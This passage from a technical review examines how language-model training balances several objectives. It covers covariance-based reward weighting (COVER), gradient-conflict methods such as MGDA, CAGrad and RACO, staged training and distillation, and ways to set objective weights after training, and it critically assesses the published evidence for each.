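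Coding and summarising also got worse under equal weights. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% when the model was also rewarded for brevity. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank to roughly four tokens. The faithfulness score, which measures how much of the model's summary also appears in the reference, rose from 0.16 to 0.79 over the same run. A few safe words can score well on this measure. There was no interference on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, or on a safety dataset where the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training.

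### Declines with positive covariances

On IFEval, the "helpfulness" reward counts words, up to 150, while the brevity reward favours responses shorter than the running average. The two conflict almost by definition, and under equal weights the helpfulness reward declined, as the covariance law predicts.

The law does not explain the fall in accuracy on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the smoothed covariance between accuracy and the clipped advantage usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, so the law predicts rising accuracy throughout, yet accuracy fell by about 15 points from its peak. The covariance for passing the tests on MBPP was almost never negative, and the covariance for coverage on XSum was negative only about 2% of the time.

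Lu and Jiang point out that covariances were at least larger while an objective was improving. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose from 8% to 90%, and 0.009 afterwards. But this is weak support for the law, because a pass-or-fail reward varies less as the pass rate approaches 100%, so its covariance with the total would shrink even if the law had nothing to do with the plateau.

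An exact version of the law helps to narrow down what went wrong. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies an identity from evolutionary biology to learning algorithms. In biology, the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with relative growth, plus a term for changes in the trait itself. A response's reward is fixed, so that term is zero here. For any update to a policy, large or small, the change in average reward on a prompt is therefore

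Cov(rₘ, π⁺/π)

The ratio π⁺/π is the factor by which the update changes each response's probability. The approximate law follows if this ratio is 1 + η · (s − s̄). When accuracy falls despite a positive covariance with the score, either the real update did not change the probabilities by this ratio, or the covariance was measured on different prompts or estimated from too few samples.

One likely reason is that prompts share the model's parameters. Suppose short answers are usually right on easy problems, so accuracy and the total reward rise together on them. An update that favours short answers on those problems will also shorten answers to hard ones, where the model needs more steps. The law sums effects within each prompt and omits this transfer between prompts.

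The difference between training and test problems may also matter. Lu and Jiang computed the covariances on training responses but measured the decline on test problems. With 32 prompts per step, 315 steps use about 10,000 prompts, so the model went through a dataset of 500 problems at least 20 times. It could have learned short answers that work on those problems but fail on new ones. The accuracy-only model trained for just as many steps but kept its longer solutions, which would explain why it lost less. Reporting accuracy on the training problems as well would test this explanation.

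A similar law for *entropy*, a measure of how varied a policy's responses are, has also matched practice poorly. It relates the change in entropy to the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that this covariance correlates only weakly with the change in entropy in real training runs, and suggests that the cause is a mismatch between the optimizer the theory assumes and the one used in training.

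Measurements at a single step can also miss effects that build up over several steps. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on several domains, such as maths, code and chat. Two measures based on gradients at a single point had correlations of −0.19 and −0.22 with later damage to a domain. A third measure covers two consecutive updates, adding up how far the second raises the probabilities of tokens that the first had lowered. Its correlation with later damage was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69, so it is promising but far from a reliable warning.

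The order of training matters too. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that training on question answering after maths damaged maths performance, while the reverse order left question answering largely stable. Once training on a domain has levelled off, small parameter changes have almost no first-order effect on its performance, so the damage depends on curvature, which is how quickly performance drops as the parameters move further. In a test on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, training on question answering lowered the maths score to 47.56. Another 45 steps of maths training raised it to 48.76, above its earlier peak, while the question-answering score only fell from 53.40 to 53.29. The model could do well on both tasks, so the earlier drop in maths was not inevitable.

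### A second account, based on how training gets stuck

The covariance law describes a single step and gives no reason why Qwen3 should do better than Qwen2.5. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. Let V be the average total for a prompt and V* its highest possible value. The condition holds if, for some positive number μ,

½ · ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

Here ‖∇V‖ measures how steeply V changes with the model's parameters. Under this condition, V is steep wherever it is well below its maximum, so training can't get stuck in a flat region far from the best total. A larger μ guarantees a steeper slope.

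Their theorem makes three assumptions. Each prompt has a single best response. Until the policy is optimal, no token has a probability above 1 − ε. And the gradients for different tokens in a response point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least c. The condition then holds with

μ = (1/2B) · [p*/(1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2B · σ_max]

where p* is the probability the model gives the best response, s* is that response's total, and no total is larger than B in size. The largest and smallest effects that a parameter change of a given size can have on the next-token scores are σ_max and σ_min. For a response of L tokens, γ is approximately σ_min · ε · √(cL).

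On this account, training should go well if the model already has a reasonable chance of writing the best response and its token gradients reinforce each other. Otherwise, training may improve only the easier objectives. The theorem does not support this explanation of Qwen3, plausible as it is, because the theorem's assumptions never allow μ to be positive. If no token has a probability above 1 − ε, a response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L. For ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, that is about 0.00003. The odds p*/(1 − p*) can't exceed 1/(εL). Since s* is at most B, c is at most 1 and σ_min is at most σ_max, the positive term in the brackets is at most about B · σ_max/√L, which is always smaller than the 2B · σ_max subtracted from it. With a negative μ, the inequality holds for every model, because its left side is never negative and its right side is never positive.

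The assumption of a single best response doesn't fit the experiments either, because many different responses to a maths problem can earn all three pass-or-fail rewards. Even if μ were positive, the guarantee would apply only to the total, which can reach its maximum while one of its parts declines.

Experiments have hardly tested this account. Lu and Jiang say that the quantities in the formula take too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so they present the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. They tried forcing the token gradients into similar directions during training, but this didn't bring the improvement they hoped for. They also tried a penalty on large token scores, which other researchers had proposed to stop easily learned features from crowding out the rest. At every strength, the penalty made the model's output random, even when accuracy was the only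 objective, so the test provides no evidence about interference.

### Raising a weight when its covariance is low

COVER, the method Lu and Jiang propose, uses the covariance law to adjust the weights during training. The developer sets a target covariance cₘ* for each objective. After each update, COVER does the following:

1. It measures the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantage on the current batch.
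2. It combines this with earlier values in a moving average c̄ₘ.
3. If c̄ₘ is below the target, it multiplies the objective's weight by exp(0.05 · (cₘ* − c̄ₘ)).

These calculations use responses that GRPO has already sampled and scored, so they add little computing time. The rule never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total weight shrinks when other weights grow.

The table shows what different targets for accuracy did on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

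| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 35.2% | 15.8 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 189 |

Targets within the covariance's usual range had no clear effect. COVER helped only with targets of 0.20 or more, which the covariance never reached, so accuracy's weight rose at every step. The method is then close to a fixed schedule that keeps raising that weight. A run with such a schedule, or with a constant accuracy weight of 60%, would show whether measuring the covariance adds anything.

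The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, equal weights gave a final accuracy of 29.9% and a target of 0.20 gave 27.6%, both with large differences between runs. A target of 0.10 gave 44.9%, with more consistent results.

On the other datasets, COVER slowed one decline and failed to prevent another:

| Dataset and objective | Before training | Equal weights | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
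| MBPP, programs that pass | 0.565 | 0.424 | 0.475 |
| MBPP, brevity | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.241 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.794 | 0.737 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.080 | 0.848 | 0.830 |

On MBPP, COVER prevented about a third of the drop in pass rate but made the outputs somewhat less brief. On XSum, it adjusted the weights too slowly. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. The share eventually reached 68%, but by then the model was writing summaries of only a few words. A larger weight on coverage has little to reinforce if none of the sampled summaries covers much of the reference.

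A low covariance can also mean that a reward hardly varies. On the safety dataset, harmlessness stayed at 0.999 throughout, so its covariance was close to zero and below any positive target. COVER therefore raised the harmlessness weight at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, although there was nothing to improve. This did no visible harm, but on a different dataset the inflated weight could affect training if harmlessness scores began to vary.

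The best evidence that the timing of COVER's adjustments matters comes from IFEval. Lu and Jiang took the average weights from COVER's run and trained a model with those weights fixed from the start.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed at COVER's averages | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

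COVER followed instructions better than either fixed setting, but its lead over equal weights was only 0.021, about the same as the variation between runs. Each fixed setting did at least as well as COVER on at least one of the three objectives, so the adjustments changed the balance between objectives without producing a model that was better on all of them.

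## Separating the updates during training

Adding rewards or losses adds their gradients, so each training step moves the model in one combined direction. That direction can make one objective worse even when another direction would have improved them all. Several methods compute each objective's gradient separately and look for a better direction before updating the model. Others train objectives at different times or in different models. Methods that compute separate gradients have beaten ordinary weighted sums in several tests on language models. But older studies of other networks found that well-tuned weighted sums did just as well, and the newer tests seldom rule out the possibility that their weighted sums were poorly tuned.

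### When two gradients conflict

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two objectives, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small step of size η in direction d changes objective i by about η · ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, where ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The gradients conflict if ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other objective.

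Suppose the programming tutor has only two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (4, 0) for being liked and g₂ = (−1, 1) for later ability. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. With equal weights, the average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Per unit of η, a step in that direction raises being liked by 6 and lowers later ability by 1. A step along (1, 2) would raise being liked by 4 and later ability by 1. The average gradient lowers later ability because g₁ is much longer than g₂ and dominates the average.

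Different weights would also have worked. With weight w on being liked, the step is (5w − 1, 1 − w), which improves both objectives for any w between 0.2 and 0.33. A weighted sum can therefore improve both objectives even when their gradients conflict.

With two objectives, no direction improves both if one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. DPO produces opposite gradients whenever two criteria rank the same pair of replies in opposite orders. On that pair, no combination of the gradients can improve both losses, so any improvement in both has to come from other pairs. With three objectives, this can happen even if no two gradients are exactly opposite. The gradients (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) add up to zero, so the changes in the three objectives also add up to zero for every small step and can't all be positive. In general, the model is at a Pareto-stationary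 point if some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero.

### Choosing a direction at each step

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri proposed in 2012, looks for a step that improves every objective:

1. Compute each objective's gradient.
2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
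3. If the length is zero, stop. Otherwise, take a step along this average.

If d is the shortest average, every gradient has an inner product with d of at least ‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d. If some gradient had a smaller inner product, shifting a little weight to that gradient would shorten the average. The step therefore improves every objective. In the example, MGDA puts a weight of 3/13 on being liked, and both objectives improve by 0.62.

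Because MGDA improves both objectives equally, one that has nearly stopped improving slows the other. Suppose later ability has almost stopped improving and its gradient has shrunk to (−0.1, 0.1). MGDA's step shrinks to about (0.002, 0.098), and being liked improves by only 0.01, although its own gradient hasn't changed. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) notes that the algorithm often favours objectives with small gradients. The developer also can't choose which balance MGDA reaches, because it stops at any Pareto-stationary point.

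Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) keeps the step close to the average gradient g₀. At each step, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define it, the method finds the direction d that maximises

minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c · ‖g₀‖

The constant c limits the correction. At c = 0 the step is the ordinary average, and as c grows very large its direction approaches MGDA's. The solution has the form

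d = g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · g_p/‖g_p‖

where g_p is another weighted average of the gradients. Its weights p minimise ⟨g_p, g₀⟩ + c · ‖g₀‖ · ‖g_p‖. The algorithm only has to search over one number per objective, which is quick even if the model has billions of parameters.

An older method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. The table compares all three methods on the example. Here PCGrad's results are also averaged instead of added, so that the steps are comparable.

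| Method | Step | Being liked | Later ability | Being liked's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.50, 0.50) | +6.00 | −1.00 | 50% |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 | 23% |
| PCGrad | (1.00, 1.50) | +4.00 | +0.50 | 29% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | +3.76 | +0.12 | 32% |

Every step in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, and the three methods only recompute the weights at each step. Recomputing the weights should help most when the best weights change a lot during training or are hard to find by trial and error. CAGrad does not always improve every objective, since later ability would still have fallen with c below about 0.45.

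Liu and colleagues prove that when c is below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, the same target as ordinary gradient descent. CAGrad may take a better path there. In a constructed problem with two parameters, ordinary gradient descent got stuck in two of five runs, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set in every run.

These methods normally need a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) for each objective. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted MGDA to deep networks and replaced the quantity MGDA minimizes with an upper bound that needs only one pass. CAGrad can save time by computing separate gradients for only a sample of the objectives at each step.

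### What tuned weighted sums achieved in 2022

Two studies in 2022 tested whether such methods improve multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared them with training on an unweighted sum of the task losses, in both image classification and reinforcement learning. The training on the sum used standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, and no specialised method consistently beat it. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods also reduce overfitting, so earlier studies may have credited them with a benefit that tools that need less computation also provide.

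*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared five specialised methods, including MGDA and PCGrad, with tuned fixed weights. The models learned to translate English into French and Chinese from about 41 million and 26 million examples, respectively. The fixed-weight runs varied the share of French from 10% to 90%, and the specialised methods trained for the same number of steps. All five methods produced results on the same trade-off front as the fixed weights. In most runs, the weights these methods produced hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

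The specialised methods did worse when French was paired with Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples. They weighted the two languages nearly equally, but a 30/70 split gave the best results on new text for both.

Xin and colleagues also found that MGDA slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. With an ordinary weighted sum, a model with four times as many layers still ran at 5.5 steps per second, and its front was better throughout. Trying only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a new method can easily look better by accident.

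These results don't settle the question for language models. Both studies mainly used fixed datasets, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning generates its own training data, so the best weights may change more. Tracing a front with weighted sums also takes many training runs, which are expensive for a large model. In 2025, Lu and colleagues noted that work on combining gradients had concentrated on simple tasks such as logistic regression.

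### Rescaling gradients before combining them

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GAPO, which addresses MGDA's preference for small gradients. In its standard form, GAPO rescales every gradient to length 1 and then applies MGDA. With two objectives, the MGDA step simply weights the rescaled gradients equally, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint.

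The researchers trained Mistral-7B with PPO to be helpful and harmless. To save memory, they computed the weights from only the last layer's gradients. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, GAPO scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 7.3 and 5.9 for MGDA. Since the two methods differ only in the rescaling, these results are good evidence that gradient size matters, just as the spread of each reward does, but they are less informative about the value of resolving conflicts.

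A variant that lets the developer set the weights outperformed an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the ordinary sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

*MGDA-Decoupled* argues that rescaling gradients treats an objective that has finished improving the same as one that hasn't. Its method uses rescaled gradients only to choose each objective's weight, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

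### Limiting the correction by the user's weights

CAGrad corrects toward whichever objective is doing worst, even if the user cares little about it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address this with RACO, a version of CAGrad for DPO that they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The user gives each objective a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step then works as follows:

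1. Compute each objective's DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, and the gradient gᵢ of that loss.
2. Form the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁·g₁ + … + wₙ·gₙ.
3. Find CAGrad's correction weights pᵢ.
4. Replace each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and wᵢ.
5. Add up the gradients using these reduced weights, rescale the result to length c · ‖g₀‖ and add it to g₀.
6. Move the parameters in the opposite direction, since the losses should fall.

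Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts on which the objectives always prefer opposite replies. The user gives the first objective a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95. At the first step, CAGrad gives the first objective 69% of the correction, and RACO cuts that objective's correction weight to 0.05. The table shows the losses after 100 steps.

| Method | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Weighted loss |
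|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO follows the user's weights more closely than CAGrad does, but the ordinary weighted sum follows them best. After a single step, RACO had a lower weighted loss than the weighted sum (0.39 compared with 0.42). But its correction pointed in almost the same direction as g₀, so it mainly made the step longer, as a higher learning rate would.

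The main theorem shows that if the gradients change smoothly, the step size is small enough and c is below 1, every limit point of training is a stationary point of the weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto-stationary. The theorem also covers c = 0, the ordinary weighted sum, so it doesn't show that RACO reaches better trade-offs. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, reducing the correction weights makes the guaranteed progress on the weighted loss faster than CAGrad's. Both results assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

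The experiments are more favourable to RACO. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts, using five settings of the weights. RACO achieved a better front than both AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model, and a weighted sum of DPO losses. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the other methods generally improved the favoured objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

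The study's metric limits where those joint gains can come from. For each objective, it averages σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)) over held-out pairs, which measures how strongly the model favours the winning summary. In 60% of the dataset, the better summary is also the longer one, so the two objectives have opposite winners. Their scores on such a pair add up to 1, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. A joint improvement must therefore come from pairs where one summary is both better and shorter. RACO may learn more from these pairs, but it can't remove the conflict on the others. RACO again had the better front in a separate test on the quality and faithfulness of newly written summaries, where this restriction doesn't apply.

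GPT-5.1 compared responses from models given safety training on BeaverTails with RACO and with the two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons on each of four models. With weights of 0.5 or 0.2, it won less than half of the comparisons in six match-ups. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which a tie counts as half a win, so results within about 11 points of 50% could be due to chance.

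Reducing the correction weights helped most when the user's weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and made little difference when they were equal. The researchers chose c separately for different groups of models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. Given the experience with translation models, the most useful check would be to tune the weighted sum's learning rate as carefully as c.

### Tolerating losses and setting priorities

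Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that avoiding conflict at every step is a mistake, because a model may have to get worse on one objective for a while to reach a much better balance. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, weakens an objective's negative advantage when the other objectives' combined advantage S is positive. It multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ), where τ controls how lenient the rule is.

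Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, with equal weights and τ = 1. An ordinary weighted sum gives it 0. The lenient rule multiplies the −1 by 0.54, so the total becomes +0.23. A response with an advantage of +0.2 on both objectives gets only +0.2. The rule can therefore favour a harmful but very helpful response over one that is slightly better than average on both.

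In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the method scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 9.3 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 5.2 and 8.9. The baselines did not include an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, so the result doesn't show that the method is better than tuning the weights in such a sum.

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMPO, which ranks objectives by priority. MMPO removes from each objective's gradient the parts that lie along the gradients of higher-priority objectives, so the remaining gradients are perpendicular. Qwen3-8B, trained with MMPO to find and explain important terms in product descriptions, scored 94.1% for completeness and 73.4% for accuracy, ahead of versions trained with GRPO and GDPO.

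The projection alone can't explain this result. In Mao and colleagues' formula, MMPO splits the summed gradient into components along perpendicular directions, then adds them back together. Because those directions span all the original gradients, this gives the same sum. The update changes only when a later step limits the size of each component. MMPO also smooths sparse rewards and corrects for bias in user feedback, and either could account for its lead.

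### Separate stages and separate experts

Developers can also separate objectives without changing how they combine gradients. Published training pipelines differ in when the objectives share an update:

- DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers wanted to avoid the forgetting that can occur when one stage follows another.
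- NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade on one domain after another. Response lengths and checking times differ greatly between domains, which makes a mixed stage harder to run. The developers report that later stages rarely damaged earlier skills.
- Xiaomi trained separate expert models for MiMo-V2-Flash and then combined their skills in one student by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own responses, and the relevant expert scores every token.

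The order of very short stages would hardly matter, because a small step along g₁ followed by one along g₂ ends up almost where a single step along their sum would. Differences build up when a stage is long enough to change the gradients or the responses that the model samples. These differences can be large. In the experiment in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, training on question answering damaged maths performance only when it came second. Mixing the tasks in one stage keeps training every skill, but the proportions must again be chosen.

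Distillation lets each expert train without interference from other domains. It also gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward usually arrives only at the end of the response. But the developer has to train all the experts and run them again while the student learns, so a fair comparison with mixed training would include that compute.

None of these arrangements resolves a conflict within a single response. The programming tutor has to balance being liked against the student's later ability in every reply. If a company trains a tutoring expert separately from a maths expert, it still has to combine the rewards for being liked and for later ability when it trains the tutoring expert.

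### Conflicts between reinforcement learning and distillation

Distillation can conflict with a reward when both update the model at the same time. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that carry out household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) or shop on a simulated website (WebShop). The teacher is the same model with written advice added to its prompt, and the student learns to act without the advice. The training loss is the reinforcement learning loss plus λ times the distillation loss.

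In one training log from WebShop, the two gradients had a negative inner product in 48.2% of 2,741 batches. Changing λ can't alter this share, because λ changes only a gradient's length, not its direction. But two unrelated gradients would also have a negative inner product about half the time, so this share isn't enough to conclude that the two losses have opposing objectives.

CORD chooses one gradient to protect, a, and changes the other, b, only when they conflict:

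b′ = b − (⟨a, b⟩/‖a‖²) · a

It then adds a and b′. To first order, the protected objective improves as fast as it would if trained alone, but the other objective may still get worse. With the tutor's two gradients and equal weights, protecting being liked gives the step (2, 0.5), which raises being liked by 8 and lowers later ability by 1.5, compared with a drop of 1 under the ordinary average. Protecting later ability gives the step (0.5, 1.5), which raises being liked by 2 and later ability by 1.

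The researchers added CORD to three existing training methods for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, protecting the reinforcement learning gradient. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Training method | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, CORD | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| SDAR | 73.8% | 77.7% | 60.7% | 64.6% |

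GRPO without distillation completed 71.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 59.2% of WebShop tasks. CORD's largest gain was for GRPO+OPSD on ALFWorld, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this method's distillation gradient doesn't depend on the teacher's scores. CORD was therefore removing part of a signal that carried no information from the teacher, so the gain is weak evidence that it can reconcile rewards with useful teaching.

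The other gains, of 1.5 to 3.9 points, could easily come from differences between training runs. Each result uses one training seed. Elsewhere in the study, CORD scored 61.9% on WebShop in one set of experiments and 55.6% in another with the same stated settings.

Another comparison raises doubts about whether removing conflict is what helps. On WebShop with λ = 0.001, removing the part of the distillation gradient that lies along the reinforcement learning gradient at every step, even when the two agreed, scored 62.7%. Removing it only during conflicts scored 59.4%, and the plain sum scored 55.8%. Protecting distillation at every step instead lowered the score to 38.9%. With λ = 0.005, all four versions scored between 61% and 62%, compared with 56.8% for the plain sum.

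Larger batches may provide some of the same benefit. In short continuations of one ALFWorld run, the plain sum rose from 52.5% to 61.8% as the batch grew from 32 to 128 responses, while CORD with reinforcement learning protected stayed between 57% and 58%. Larger batches gave better gradient estimates but also meant fewer updates, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

CORD requires an extra backward pass, and updating the model took 1.78 times as long in a separate timing test. The researchers estimate that a whole training iteration takes only about 1.2 times as long, because generating responses and running the environment take up most of it.

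## Changing the balance after training

Users who want a different balance from the one a company trained into its tutor can ask for it in the prompt, with mixed success. Other methods let them set a weight for each objective. These methods average the parameters of several models, train one model to follow stated weights, or mix several models' predictions. They take much less computation than training a model for every balance, and the best of them have done about as well in tests. But users can't be sure how the model will behave at a given weight, which matters most when the weight is on safety.

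### What the trained model doesn't record

*One Model for All* (2026) observes that standard training commits a model to a single average preference. If training reached its optimum, a developer can use the formula behind DPO to calculate the difference between two responses' weighted totals from the trained model and the reference policy. For example, the developer could find that the pasted loop's total was 0.1 higher than the hint's.

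With weights of 1, 0.5 and 1, that difference was the sum of +0.6 for being liked and −0.5 for later ability. Contributions of +0.1 and 0 would have produced the same model, because the model contains only the sum. The developer needs to know both parts to predict the effect of changing a weight, since halving the weight on being liked makes the hint win in the first case but not in the second.

The developer can change only how strongly the model favours high totals. Combining the two policies as π₀^(1−a) · π^a, and rescaling, multiplies every difference between totals by a, so the balance between the objectives stays the same.

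### One run for each setting

The direct solution is to train a separate model for every set of weights users might want. If the weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 settings, three give 66, four give 286 and five give 1,001. In the experiments for *Which Preferences to Train On?*, training LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at all 11 settings of two objectives took 101.94 GPU hours. At that rate, the 66 settings of three objectives would take about 610 GPU hours.

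MODPO avoids reinforcement learning but not this cost. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, point out that it needs a separate model for each set of weights. Suppose a developer has a reward model r₁ for one objective and preference pairs for the other. Let h again be the quantity inside the σ of DPO's loss. For the policy that is best for the weighted sum,

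h = w₁ · (r₁(y⁺) − r₁(y⁻)) + w₂ · (r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻))

Solving for the difference in r₂ and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that doesn't contain r₂:

L = −log σ([h − w₁ · (r₁(y⁺) − r₁(y⁻))]/w₂)

The developer can reuse r₁ for other settings, but the weights are part of the loss, so changing them means training again.

### What a prompt can change

Users can ask for a different balance without retraining the model, but models often change more than the user asked for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested requests to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal or easier to read. Every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, had severe side effects. More detailed instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Newer models may do better.

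Training can make a model much more responsive to such requests. *Which Preferences to Train On?* tested prompts that stated percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." After a model was trained to follow percentages for one pair of objectives, its behavior on a different pair varied over a range four to five times as wide as before that training. It had apparently learned to act on stated weights in general. The original model had 7 billion parameters and little other training, so the gap would probably be smaller for a leading assistant.

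### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one expert model per objective, all from the same starting point. If θᵢ stands for the parameters of expert i, the user's model has the parameters

θ = λ₁·θ₁ + … + λₙ·θₙ

where the λ are weights that add up to 1. The user can set them directly or try several combinations on sample prompts and keep the best. The averaged model then generates text at the normal cost, although a company whose users all want different weights has to build many such models.

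Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may not produce a working network. The method relies on *linear mode connectivity*, which here means that the averaged model scores at least as high on every objective as the average of the experts' scores, taken with the same weights. Rame and colleagues prove that this holds approximately in a simplified setting where the experts stay close to their starting point. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

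In tests on LLaMA-7B, averaging two experts worked about as well as training a separate model for each setting. The comparison used the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit summaries, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for separate training.

However, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the best policy for a weighted sum may not be among the averaged models. They also give a simple example of averaging failing. An attention layer multiplies two parameter matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves its output unchanged, but averaging a model equally with its sign-reversed copy sets both matrices to zero. The example shows that two models can behave identically and still average badly, although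 experts that start from the same model are unlikely to differ so drastically.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, score existing responses with reward models, write the scores into the prompts, and fine-tune the model to reproduce each response. The model learns what a response with given scores looks like. Later, the method converts the user's weights into target scores. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give the rule for n objectives:

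- if an objective's weight w is at least 1/n, the target is its maximum score;
- otherwise, the target is n·w of the way from its minimum to its maximum.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the prompt sets the target for the first objective at its maximum and the target for the second at 60% of its range. With equal weights, it sets both targets at the maximum, which may be impossible to reach if the objectives conflict. The method is attractive because it takes less compute. Yang and colleagues report using only about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning.

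Gupta and colleagues train on the weights themselves. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights and write it at the start of the prompt.
2. Sample two responses and score both on every objective.
3. Label the response with the higher weighted total as preferred.
4. Update the model with the DPO loss.

In tests on a small PaLM 2 model, MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the responses, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'.

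The results depend on which weights the model is trained on. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On summarisation, drawing mostly balanced weights made the responses cluster around one point, whatever the user asked for. The developer therefore has to tune the distribution of weights for each task.

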